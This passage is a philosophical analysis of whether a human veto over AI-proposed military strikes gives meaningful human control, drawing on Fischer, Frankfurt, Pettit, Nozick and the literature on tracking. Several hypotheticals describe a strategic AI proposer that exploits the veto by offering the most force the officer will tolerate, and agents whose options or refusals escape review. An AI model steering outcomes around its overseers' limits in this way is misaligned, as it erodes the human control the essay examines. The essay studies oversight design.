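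Now suppose that the officer has an override window but the abort button is dead. She sees a good reason to stop the strike and does nothing out of laziness. In Fischer's similar case, John sees a drowning child and walks on out of laziness, unaware that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save it. An override window that closes too late for an abort to take effect is like a variant of the case in which the child drowns one second after John decides. Likewise, the officer is responsible in both cases for not trying to stop the strike, but not for failing to stop it. A broken override therefore leaves her with far less responsibility for the outcome than a broken approval requirement does.

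### An officer who almost never rejects

Suppose the officer has approved 500 proposals in a row. That alone doesn't show that she lacks control, because perhaps none of them deserved rejection. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns what she would have done if there had been a sufficient reason to refuse.

The test is easy to pass. The officer needs a coherent grasp of the reasons for and against strikes, but she has to react to only one of them in one possible situation. She meets this second requirement if she would refuse to bomb her own headquarters. Fischer and Ravizza defended this weak requirement by claiming that if a mechanism reacts to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to any such reason. If they are right, the officer has guidance control of all 500 approvals, including any she gave to avoid an argument with her superior when she saw that the strike was wrong. The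 verdict seems correct in those cases, since she could have refused and chose not to.

The claim is less convincing for people who find it very hard to react. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man with agoraphobia who has stayed indoors for years. He would not go out even for his daughter's wedding, though he knows he has every reason to, but he would leave if the house were on fire. His reacting to that one reason hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. Michael McKenna has also questioned whether one reaction can establish such a general capacity. The example is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza because they treat phobias as excuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that one of Fischer and Ravizza's cases is an agoraphobic who cannot bring himself to go into the street to help someone.

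A defender can answer that the fire sets off a different mechanism, such as panic, and so reveals nothing about the one that keeps the man at home. This reply preserves the excuse only if the defender can tell one mechanism from another. Fischer admits he has no explicit criterion for that and relies on clear cases.

The same answer makes the test harder for the officer to pass. Suppose she skims most files in a few seconds and reads closely only when she sees the word "hospital". Her close reading responds to reasons. But if skimming is a different mechanism, it must pass the test without help from the hospital cases, which means she would have to notice a good reason to refuse, and act on it, while still skimming. A long run of approvals is compatible with control if she reads every file carefully, but if she skims, the rejections she would have made after a careful reading are not evidence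 that she controlled the approvals she gave without one.

Receptivity raises a further problem. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) describes a person who acts against a reason he could not have recognised. It seems wrong to hold him responsible, yet he can satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, which require only a general pattern of recognising reasons. An officer who understands that schools are protected is in this position if the file leaves out the school next to the target. The risk is greater for someone who responds to proposals than for someone who plans a strike herself, because the proposer may also decide what goes into the file.

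### The driver coasting downhill

So far the officer has control over whether a proposal goes ahead. Defenders of the veto might hope that her readiness to step in also gives her control over the whole course of events. The best support for this idea is an example Frankfurt published in 1978. A car coasts downhill under gravity alone, and its driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the controls. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" (quoted in Carter) and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

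The officer seems to be in a similar position, since she watches while something else produces the movement, satisfied with what she sees and ready to intervene. If the driver's unused power amounts to guidance, hers might too, but the driver has several advantages over her.

First, the driver can steer. Frankfurt counts behaviour as purposive when its course can be adjusted to compensate for interfering forces, and the driver can correct the car's course if it drifts towards the verge. The officer can only refuse. In the earlier example, refusing 9 would have left the total force at 3, which is just as far from the 6 she wanted. She is more like a train passenger who can reach the emergency brake. Nobody would say that the passenger is driving the train, even if she is happy with the route and ready to stop the train in a crisis.

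The driver can also see the bend ahead, the side road and the oncoming lorry, so he knows what he could do instead of carrying on. The officer has a full file on a single strike, but she may still not know that a smaller one was possible.

Unlike gravity, a strategic proposer also adapts to what the person with the power to intervene will tolerate. The officer's acceptance therefore shows only that she considers the strike at least as good as the fallback. The driver's lack of objection is much better evidence that things are going as he wishes.

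Finally, a driver has usually chosen the journey, which matters in a dispute over Frankfurt's example. In 1997 Mele took the driver to intend to coast and argued that this intention, as a cause of the coasting, helps make it his action. Carter reports two cases that Mele used against Frankfurt. In one, the driver coasts happily and never tries to intervene, but a mind-reading demon would have paralysed him if he had tried. His coasting still seems to be something he does, although he could not have changed it. In the other, a reckless driver has decided to keep coasting whatever happens. His coasting also seems to be an action, even though he is not prepared to intervene.

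If Mele is right, the driver was in control because of his own plan, not because he was ready to intervene. A person who only waits to veto someone else's plan has no equivalent plan. An officer who approves a strike does intend it to happen, but she forms that intention after the system has determined its content.

Carter defends a version of Frankfurt's view. He rejects the demon case and all cases like it, and he answers the reckless driver case by distinguishing two senses of "prepared". A person is prepared in the thick sense only if he has some desire or intention to step in if necessary, and in the thin sense if he is able to step in. Carter imagines the reckless driver heading for a cliff, determined not to stop, until he sees his family across the road and brakes. This driver was prepared in the thin sense throughout.

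The thin sense may be enough to make coasting an action, but it is too weak for control over an AI system. By that standard, an officer would be in control of every strike she could stop, including those she had resolved to approve without reading. Carter grants that an ability does not explain why a person acts. The reckless driver could have braked at any moment of his descent, and his concern for his family explains why he braked when he did. Likewise, the officer's ability to refuse cannot explain why the system proposed 9 and not 6.

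### Standby causes

A standby power may explain something else. The political philosopher Philip Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, asked how economists can explain behaviour by self-interest when people mostly act from habit, friendship or a sense of what is proper. He answered that self-interest can be *virtually* present. Someone helps a friend without thinking of his own advantage. If helping began to seriously harm his interests, he would notice, start to weigh them, and probably act differently. Until then, self-interest is a standby cause, which has no effect but would have one if needed.

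Pettit illustrates this with a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. The posts explain why the ball's course is *resilient*, since they would absorb a disturbing force or return the ball to its path, but not why the ball started to roll straight or why it continues to.

The officer's unused veto keeps the total force between 3 and 9, and it would keep the total there even if someone retuned the system to prefer 15 or 20. This is a form of control, because the limits would change if her values did. Within those limits, however, the system's scoring rule determines the total.

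Pettit's posts also have an advantage over a veto, because they can put the ball back on its line, whereas a refusal stops it. A refusal has the same result only when the fallback is what the officer wanted anyway.

Standby control also needs signals that prompt a person to reconsider at the right time. Pettit lists several: the situation is unusual, he has come off badly in it before, his own behaviour is drifting, or others in his position are doing better. An officer reading a file might notice the first two. The last is the one that could reveal a missing option, for example if she learned that another unit had achieved the same result with less force, but she is unlikely to learn that from a file about one proposed strike.

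### Authors and editors

Pettit also applied the idea of virtual control to politics. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) starts from the view that democracy should make government follow public reasons, the considerations that people generally accept as relevant to public policy. A government can overlook a policy that public reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one that they do not support, a false positive. Elections guard against false negatives because candidates compete to find and propose good policies. Rights to challenge a decision guard against false positives, such as policies that serve only a majority or a well-connected elite. Pettit compares these two kinds of popular control to the work of an author and an editor, respectively.

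He notes that a newspaper editor controls what the paper prints in three ways. She has *virtual control* over articles she leaves alone, because she could have stepped in, and she shares responsibility for them with the author. She has *inhibitory control* when writers anticipate her objections and censor themselves. She has *interventional control* when she rejects an article, amends it or negotiates changes.

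An officer with a veto has a reduced version of the editor's job, since she can intervene only by rejecting. She shares responsibility for the strikes she lets through, which agrees with Fischer's account of omissions. She may also have inhibitory control, because a strategic system proposes only what she will accept. In the earlier example, though, she was no better off than under a system that ignored her limits, so a proposer can carefully account for a person's objections and still give her nothing she values.

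The reduced job does not protect her against false negatives. The strike that would bring the total to 6 is available and is the one her reasons support, but it never reaches her, even if she examines every proposal without a mistake. Pettit wanted democracies to have both kinds of control because good editing cannot make up for missing authors. In his scheme the people hold both roles, as voters and as challengers. He cites the seventeenth-century writer James Harrington, who wanted a small senate to propose measures and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them. Human beings still did the proposing in Harrington's design. If an AI system replaces the senate and the assembly keeps only its vote, people keep only the editorial role.

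Some editorial powers can achieve more than a veto. Editors publish guidelines so that they have fewer bad articles to reject, and Pettit counts this as contestation in advance. Suppose the officer can set a ceiling on the total force before the system makes its proposal. The system is aimed at using as much force as she will allow, so it proposes 8 under a ceiling of 8 and 6 under a ceiling of 6. Setting a rule beforehand can therefore secure her ideal when refusing a proposal afterwards cannot. But she has to know in which direction the system's aims differ from hers, and a ceiling that suits one position may be wrong for the next.

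Pettit admits that the two roles blend in practice, and that an editor who negotiates over a text can come to look like a co-author. A person who can only refuse cannot become a co-author in this way. By the standards of Fischer and Pettit, her unused veto can make her responsible for letting an action through and give her control over the limits of what happens, if the way she actually reviews proposals responds to reasons, but it does not give her control over which of the acceptable actions takes place. The republican writers Pettit admires asked for more than this. John Trenchard, an eighteenth-century radical, wrote that "only the Checks put upon Magistrates make Nations free", but he then described a free people as one that sets its magistrates' bounds and prescribes the rules by which they act.

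## The tracking condition applied to a veto

Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns how one person comes to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened it to cover people and machines together. If a commander acts through a weapon, the weapon is part of the mechanism that has to respond to reasons. For an officer with a veto, that mechanism also includes the software that picked the target.

### What the condition requires

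According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a decision-making system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They call this necessary condition *tracking*, and it applies however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effect. A system that fails it may be efficient and even achieve worthy goals, but it resembles a person acting under a powerful drug, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it.

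A system is responsive only if its behaviour varies with the reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with temperature but not with humidity. Their other example is someone who accepts a new job only when the salary is higher. That person tracks money rather than interest, even if every job so far has also been interesting.

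Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use "system" to mean the human operators and the interfaces that support their decisions, as well as the software. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that for a self-driving car, the system also includes the surrounding traffic and the legal and political institutions that govern it. In the running example, the system consists of the software, the file on the officer's screen, her means of approving or rejecting, and the officer herself. The software therefore does not have to understand why a child's life matters, as long as something in the system makes the strike depend on it. But the officer's good judgement is not enough if the system keeps it from affecting what happens.

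### Nozick's two conditionals

The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to separate knowledge from lucky belief. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with a tennis fan who sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal and switches off the television, sure that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final between the same players. Federer does go on to win, so the fan's belief is true as well as reasonable, but it is not knowledge.

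In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), an abridgement of work from 1981, a person who knows that *P* has a true belief that also meets two conditions:

- If *P* were false, the person would not believe it.
- If *P* were true, the person would believe it.

The tennis fan fails the first condition, because the fan would have believed in Federer's victory even if he had gone on to lose.

Nozick argues that the second condition is needed even though the belief is already true. In his example, a man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain and give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. He meets the first condition, because he would not believe this if he were somewhere else. Yet the operators could have given him any belief, including the belief that he was not in a tank. The first condition, Nozick writes, "tells us only half the story". It covers what the man would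 believe if *P* were false, but not what he would believe if *P* were true.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace the believer with a method that a soldier uses to find out whether children are present at a target. The method would indicate children if they were present and would not if they were absent. They accept that a probabilistic system can qualify, and they let the required reliability depend on the purpose.

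A method can give correct answers and still fail these conditions. Their example is a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It makes no errors, but only because the wolves in its pictures stand in snow. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf.

For the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) hand-picked 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the program labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers had deliberately trained a bad program to test whether people would notice.

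The researchers showed ten of the program's answers, eight correct and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the program to work well in the real world. The researchers then showed the same pictures with explanations that marked the parts of the image behind each answer. After that, only three students trusted the program, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small, and all the students saw the explanations second, so some may have become suspicious because the researchers asked again. Even so, before seeing the explanations, more than a third of these trained students had trusted a program that responded to the wrong thing.

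### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more than accurate detection for a system to be under human control. The system must keep the human's beliefs in line with the facts, and its behaviour must also follow the human's moral reasons. If the people at a target turn out to be young men carrying explosives and not children, for example, they may be legitimate targets. The commander's reasons then change, and the system's behaviour has to change with them.

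Tracking is a test of control, not of whether the outcome is morally good, so the reasons tracked can be bad ones. A commander might knowingly choose a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war and use it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are wrong, and that she is culpable.

They did not work out what the condition implies for someone who can only accept or reject proposals, so the verdicts on the three cases below are not theirs. In each case the officer is attentive and has ample time, and no proposal takes effect without the officer's approval.

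### A child at the target

The system proposes a noon strike on an arms store. The officer sees a child at the gate in the drone video and rejects the proposal, so no strike takes place.

The relevant reason is the child's presence. As long as the officer watches the video and decides accordingly, the strike would not happen if a child were there, and it would happen if no child were there and nothing else counted against it. The software may be unable to detect a child, but the whole system still tracks this reason because the officer is part of it.

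An officer who rejected every proposal would never kill a child, but she would refuse whether or not a child was present. Under an override window, the officer would also have to notice the child in time.

Even in this favourable case, a veto makes the outcome respond to a reason against a proposal only if that reason makes the proposal worse than the fallback. In the earlier example, the officer's ideal was a total force of 6 and the fallback was 3. If the system proposes 8, she has a reason to object to the extra 2. She approves anyway because 8 is closer to 6 than 3 is, so her objection does not affect the outcome.

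### A less harmful strike that nobody proposed

Now suppose there is no child at the gate, but shoppers from a nearby market will be in the street at noon. A smaller bomb at three in the morning, when the street is empty, would destroy the store just as well. The system proposes only the noon strike. The officer thinks destroying the store justifies the risk to the shoppers if the alternative is to leave it standing, so she approves.

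The test for tracking is to vary the reason and see whether the outcome varies:

1. The officer's "yes" leads to the noon strike and her "no" leads to no strike. She cannot bring about anything else.
2. Suppose the night strike is possible. The system proposes the noon strike, she approves it, and the bomb falls at noon.
3. Suppose the night strike is impossible because the enemy will move the weapons at dusk. The system proposes the noon strike, she approves it, and the bomb falls at noon.
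4. The reason to wait for the night is present in one situation and absent in the other, but the outcome is the same. The system does not track that reason.

More knowledge would not solve the problem. Suppose a colleague tells the officer about the night strike. She can now reject the noon strike because a better one exists, so the reason for the night strike does affect the outcome. But her veto does not bring about the night strike. It leaves the store standing, which she considers worse than bombing it at noon. Refusing would help only if the system then made another proposal and was able to generate the night strike.

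The same holds for any veto over a single proposal. Let *a* be the proposed action, *f* the fallback, and *b* an action outside the option set.

| Order in which the officer's reasons rank the actions | Outcome | Is it the action her reasons favour most? |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *f* | *a* | Yes |
| *f*, then *a* | *f* | Yes |
| *b*, then *a*, then *f* | *a* | No |
| *b*, then *f*, then *a* | *f* | No |

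Her reasons can determine whether the outcome is *a* or *f*, but they cannot make it *b*, however strongly they favour *b*. A veto therefore secures a counterpart of Nozick's first condition, because a strike worse than the fallback would not happen, but not of his second, because the best available strike might never be proposed to her. In this respect she resembles the man in the tank, whose beliefs depend on what the operators choose to send him.

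Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system's behaviour must covary with a human's reasons "for carrying out X or omitting X". The officer's veto makes the noon strike depend on her reasons both for carrying it out and for omitting it, but it does neither for the night strike, which will not happen whatever she thinks of it.

A strategic proposer's proposals do vary with the officer's values. With the fallback at 3, it would propose 9 if her ideal were 6, and 7 if her ideal were 5. The outcome follows her reasons in a regular way but overshoots her ideal each time. On Kozlovski's stricter reading of the condition, tracking means that a system identifies the relevant reasons, weighs them against each other and acts on the balance. A system that delivers 7 when the balance of the officer's reasons favours 5 fails this standard.

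### A proposal with the wrong description

The file lists a building as a barracks, but it is a school where families are sheltering. The officer would never knowingly approve a strike on a school. She reads the file carefully and approves the strike because she believes the building is a barracks.

If the building really were a barracks and the file stayed the same, the strike would still go ahead. The officer would refuse if the file listed the same building as a school. The strike therefore depends on the file's description rather than the building itself, much as the classifier's answers depended on the snow. The officer's values are sound and her veto works, but her beliefs do not track the facts, so half of the double requirement is not met.

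Buijsman and Veluwenkamp observe that decision-makers in such settings reason with the information a system gives them and act on the options it presents. In this case, the information includes a wrong description and the options leave out the night strike.

The information can still be faulty when a description happens to be correct. Nozick discusses a driver, Henry, who sees a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché imitations. Henry does not know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of a fake. An officer who approves a strike on a real barracks is in Henry's position if the software also lists the local schools as barracks. If the software would make that mistake only in a distant country, her approval may still track the facts.

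Errors do less damage when people know about them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that doesn't. Similarly, an officer who knew that the software always counted only half the people in a building could double the figure.

A description can also mislead if the officer and the software apply a category differently. The software might class anyone who carries a long object as "armed", while the officer takes the word to mean carrying a weapon. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose that the humans and AI agents in a system should have compatible representations.

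Better information could fix the problem in this case without giving the officer any new power. An explanation like those the students saw might show that the software identifies barracks by the lorries parked outside. An explanation would not fix the problem in the night strike case. An explanation of the noon proposal need not mention other strikes, and even if it did, the officer could not order one of them.

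### How much responsiveness is enough

A defender of the veto can reply that this analysis is too strict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the relevant reasons only "in a sufficient number of occasions", and what is sufficient depends on the setting. They would expect a service robot in healthcare to respond more to a user's distress than a similar robot in a shop. A system that usually proposes a reasonable strike might then meet the condition even if it sometimes misses a better one.

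This reply is persuasive if the omissions are rare and follow no pattern. But if the developers gave the software no data on small bombs, it will miss the same reason every time that reason arises, and having a smaller bomb available is an ordinary circumstance.

Counting occasions can also hide a failure. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. Each refusal of a meeting is justified on its own, for example because the slot is already full. But over a week the secretary turns away a disproportionate number of students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head is committed to mentoring and would object to this pattern, but could not see it from any single refusal.

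If she had held a veto over each refusal, she might have approved them all. Baum and colleagues conclude that reviewing actions one at a time does not let a person set the wider plans and values by which they would judge the whole series. The secretary is hypothetical, but the reasoning also applies to targeting. A hundred noon strikes, each better than no strike, could add up to a campaign that the officer would have rejected as a whole.

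### Reasons that come from someone else

Another reply is that reasons other than the officer's also count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, so a system need not always track the operator's reasons if it sufficiently tracks those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) similarly describes control that people can have without operating the machine. In automated driving, for example, designers, regulators and society can exert control by updating the system remotely.

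On this view, the absence of the night strike may itself reflect a human reason. Perhaps lawmakers banned night strikes in towns because crews cannot identify people in the dark. The option set then tracks the lawmakers' reason, since the software would have offered the night strike if they had thought otherwise. If the option is missing only because the training data happened to contain no small bombs, its absence does not track any human reason. A narrow option set is therefore compatible with tracking, but the tracking comes from the lawmakers' rule rather than from the veto.

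Rules about what a system may do can also be one-sided in the same way as a veto. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to define the domain in which a system is morally permitted to operate. They compare this to the accepted use of a hammer, which is for driving nails and not for injuring people. Such a boundary excludes bad actions from the system's options, but does not by itself ensure that the options include good ones.

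### A proposer that already carries human reasons

A more promising reply is that a well-designed proposer would have found the night strike. Baum and colleagues describe how a person might achieve this by writing a "normative agenda" before an AI agent starts work. The agenda states the purposes of the task, the limits on what the agent may do, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand control back. The person later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The agenda counts as working only if changing it changes the agent's behaviour.

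Suppose the officer's agenda requires the system to prefer, among strikes with the same military effect, the one that endangers the fewest civilians. If the night strike is possible, the system proposes it and she approves. Otherwise, the system proposes the noon strike. The outcome now tracks the reason it failed to track before, although her veto has not changed.

Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account, not an experiment. They concede that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless an available mechanism makes the agent responsive to it. They also keep human intervention as a complement, for situations where the agenda tells the agent to stop and ask. A veto is useful in those situations because a person can use it to block an action for a reason that nobody foresaw when writing the agenda.

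Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon without any veto by setting limits on its operation and defining its targets before they launch it. Nobody can guide or override it afterwards, but in Wood's view it still acts as an extension of the will of the people who launched it.

Wood also doubts that control requires tracking. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, even though a colleague who may fall ill in the cold is coming to a meeting. The thermostat does not track this moral reason to keep the office warm. Wood maintains that the owner still controls the thermostat but has neglected an obligation to the colleague.

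If Wood is right, the officer could control a strike that does not track her reasons. But his thermostat example gives little support to the claim that a veto provides such control, because the owner chose the temperature that the thermostat maintains. The officer chose neither the hour nor the bomb, so she is more like a visitor who is only allowed to switch the heating off.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

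A veto is not enough to satisfy the tracking condition. In the night strike case, the outcome does not reflect a relevant reason, even though the officer understands the proposal, has time to think and is free to refuse.

A veto is not necessary either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that meaningful control always requires a human decision shortly before each attack, but they think current weapons could not track the relevant reasons if used to start attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings. Changes to the surroundings can sometimes replace supervision. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians may still be under control, even if no passenger has a veto, if planners give it a separate lane, because the reasons it cannot respond to never arise there.

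In a particular system, though, a veto may be indispensable. If the software cannot detect children, the system can respond to their presence only because the officer can stop the strike. How much her veto contributes to tracking depends on what the rest of the system misses, and it can make up only for missed reasons against a proposal.

Because tracking must be demonstrable, this limit matters in practice. A proper test has to vary the reasons, since a long record of acceptable strikes does not demonstrate tracking, just as correct answers did not show that the classifier recognised wolves. Trainers could insert a child into the video and see whether the officer refuses, or make a smaller bomb available and see whether the software ever proposes it. The officer might refuse every time she sees a child, and the software might still never propose the smaller bomb.

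## Whose reasons count, and what happens when reasons do not settle the choice

A system that tracks human reasons has to track particular people's reasons, and even one person's reasons can conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human, moral and relevant. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* argues that the condition does not indicate which people and which reasons are relevant, and that society has to make most of that choice but should not try to settle it permanently. Philosophers have since tried to make the condition more precise, and their proposals affect how much a veto can help to meet it.

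### Proximal and distal reasons

A driver steers right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Each of these reasons explains the turn. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order such reasons by how closely they influence behaviour. The intention to steer right is a *proximal* reason and the plan to get home is a *distal* one. Norms such as traffic laws, and the values behind them, are even more distal.

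Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex than proximal ones, but only a reason's position relative to other reasons matters. A person on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars waits about 14 minutes for it to respond, but the intention to avoid a crater is still the most proximal reason for the turn. The proximal-distal scale also helps identify whose reasons are involved. Drivers typically supply the proximal ones, and governments supply distal ones through the law.

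Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves but return control to the driver at any moment. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and crashed into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The company replied that he had not been monitoring the car properly.

Such a car does well if judged only by proximal reasons. It steers, brakes and changes mode whenever a competent driver wants it to, and it would have stopped if this driver had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that reason. It failed to detect the lorry. It also failed to detect that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and pull into the emergency lane.

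This driver had more than a veto, since he could steer as well as stop, but his plan to arrive safely could affect the car only while he was paying attention. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful human control. An automated system that responded to the driver's plan by itself would have given him more of it.

They sketch a simple rule for such a system, which is to respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving herself home in thick fog. The car lets her, but it takes over and swerves when she heads for a wreck she has not seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. In the other story, John sees the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells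 him to help, because the legal duty to rescue outranks both his wish to accelerate and his plan to go home.

John's case poses a problem for anyone who equates control with the power to say no. Under the same rule, software could carry out a strike that the officer had refused, if her refusal conflicted with a more distal order from her commanders. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on this rule, and they note that other policies could give individual freedom priority. They are right to be cautious, because a reason does not gain authority just by being more distal. An unlawful order from headquarters, for example, is more distal than an officer's refusal to carry it out, but it should not override that refusal.

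### Pursuing a plan by refusing proposals

The officer vetoes proposals one at a time, so the system receives only a proximal "not this one" from her, but her reasons for refusing can still be distal. Suppose she wants to cut off supplies to an enemy garrison but keep one bridge open for ambulances. The system proposes the bridges as targets one by one, and she refuses the widest and approves the rest. Her plan shapes the outcome even though she only answers yes or no.

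The plan succeeded because the system happened to propose every target it required. If most of the supplies arrive through a railway tunnel that the system never proposes, the plan fails and the officer has nothing to refuse. Also, only she knows the plan. If another officer takes over at midnight and the system proposes the wide bridge again, he may approve it, because her earlier refusal left no record of her reason. A veto can keep individual actions consistent with a distal reason, but whether anyone pursues that reason depends on the proposer.

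People often control things through distal reasons alone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a bus passenger chooses where to go and when, and leaves the route and the speed to others. An officer with only a veto can stop an action, as the passenger cannot, but the system chooses the goal.

### Good reasons and actual motives

Most writers on meaningful human control describe the reasons a system should track as intentions, plans or goals. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that these are the wrong things to track. He imagines Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. That belief and that desire are her *motivating reason*. A *normative reason* is a fact that really counts in favour of an action, and if it is not going to rain, Alida has no such reason to take the umbrella. She could also go wrong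 by failing to see that rain is a reason to take one. Both kinds of reason can be close to a particular action or far removed from it, since people can be mistaken about whether to turn right and about how to live.

Veluwenkamp's argument for normative reasons starts from the theories of responsibility on which tracking rests. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's deny that an addict with irresistible cravings controls her drug-taking. She acts on a motivating reason, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If tracking gets its plausibility from such theories, it must concern good reasons too.

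This makes a veto less valuable in itself. The officer who approved a strike on a school because the file called it a barracks had a motivating reason but no normative one. She could also refuse to strike a rocket launcher in a field because she mistook two scarecrows for farmers. If only normative reasons matter, a system that ignored her refusal would track those reasons better than one that obeyed it.

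Kozlovski thinks that tracking only normative reasons would sometimes go wrong. In his example, a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. Yet he finds it sensible for a car to refuse when a passenger wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, so he needs a way to tell the two cases apart. The moral boundaries that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose could help. Designers could forbid the car both to drive on lawns and to judge a passenger's choice of destination.

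Defenders of the veto can use the gambler's case to argue for it without relying on the human's good judgement. People may be entitled to have some of their decisions respected even when they are wrong, and a refusal to kill is a strong candidate. Such an entitlement would justify obeying the officer about the scarecrows, but it would not show that she controls what the system proposes.

### Reasons that hold for everyone

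Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted people to be able to use their scale to identify who controls a system by finding whose reasons it follows. Veluwenkamp argues that normative reasons may be unable to do this. If a street is crowded with shoppers, the officer, her commander and the software's developers all have the same reason not to bomb it. Philosophers call such a reason *agent-neutral*. An *agent-relative* reason depends on who has it. A man who visits his mother because she is his mother has an agent-relative reason. If he visits her because it will produce a certain amount of happiness, his reason is agent-neutral, and he would have equal reason to visit anyone else if that produced as much.

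Classical utilitarians, who hold that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness, think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer. Even if a system followed the right reasons perfectly, that would not show whose control it was under. Veluwenkamp imagines a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If it kills someone unjustly, no one can tell from the rule which person is responsible.

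Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the tracking condition could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many ethical theories. They could instead say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are mental states, but they would then lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. He prefers the third response, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and to rely for that on the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

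His objection is less damaging if only some reasons are agent-neutral. An officer, for instance, has special duties to the soldiers under her command, so a system that gave their safety the weight she must give it would reflect her position in particular. But the reasons for protecting civilians apply to everyone. If the software proposes a night strike to spare the shoppers, the proposal fits the reasons of the officer, the lawmakers and the developers equally well.

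A veto helps here in one respect. If the officer stops a strike by pressing "reject", her refusal identifies her as the person who stopped it, whereas a proposal that agrees with her reasons does not identify her in this way.

### Law or the clarinet

The night strike was a better option that the system failed to propose. Kozlovski asks what happens when no option is best. On a common view of rational choice, any option is either better than another, worse than it, or exactly as good. A rational person takes the better one, and if the two are equal she picks at random, as a shopper might take either of two identical tins.

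The philosopher Joseph Raz thought this view left something out. He held that people usually have several options, each of which they could reasonably choose or pass up. In his example, a person must commit irrevocably to a career in law or as a clarinettist. Even if neither career is better, Raz thought nobody could seriously claim that they were exactly equal in value. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make it the better choice, but an undecided musician could reasonably stay undecided after hearing about the extra money.

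Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*, because the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the two are equal. Reasons can still settle some comparisons. Justice has no unit of measurement, but an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair, unbiased quotas.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, describes such options as *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that a person can settle a choice between them by committing herself to one, which creates a new reason for that option and makes it the most rational choice for her. Someone who commits herself to music is therefore not guessing at an existing answer. Chang calls this "the point at which we come into our own as self-governing agents".

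Other philosophers blame vagueness. It may be unclear whether Alex is balder than Bobby because "balder" has two reasonable definitions, and settling the matter means adopting one of them arbitrarily. A scoring rule in a decision-support system does something similar when it fixes how much each consideration counts. On this account too, the reasons alone do not settle the choice. A machine could discover the answer only if one option really were better and people were unable to tell.

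Kozlovski argues that none of the proposals for refining tracking deals with this problem. Normative reasons themselves often leave a choice open, because a moral boundary rules out some options but may still allow several. He takes the proximity scale to give each reason a numerical value, and objects that this may invent a unit of measurement where none exists. His example is a commander whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages. Commanders have responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions, and Kozlovski thinks it absurd to calculate an ideal response by assigning precise weights to everything that matters.

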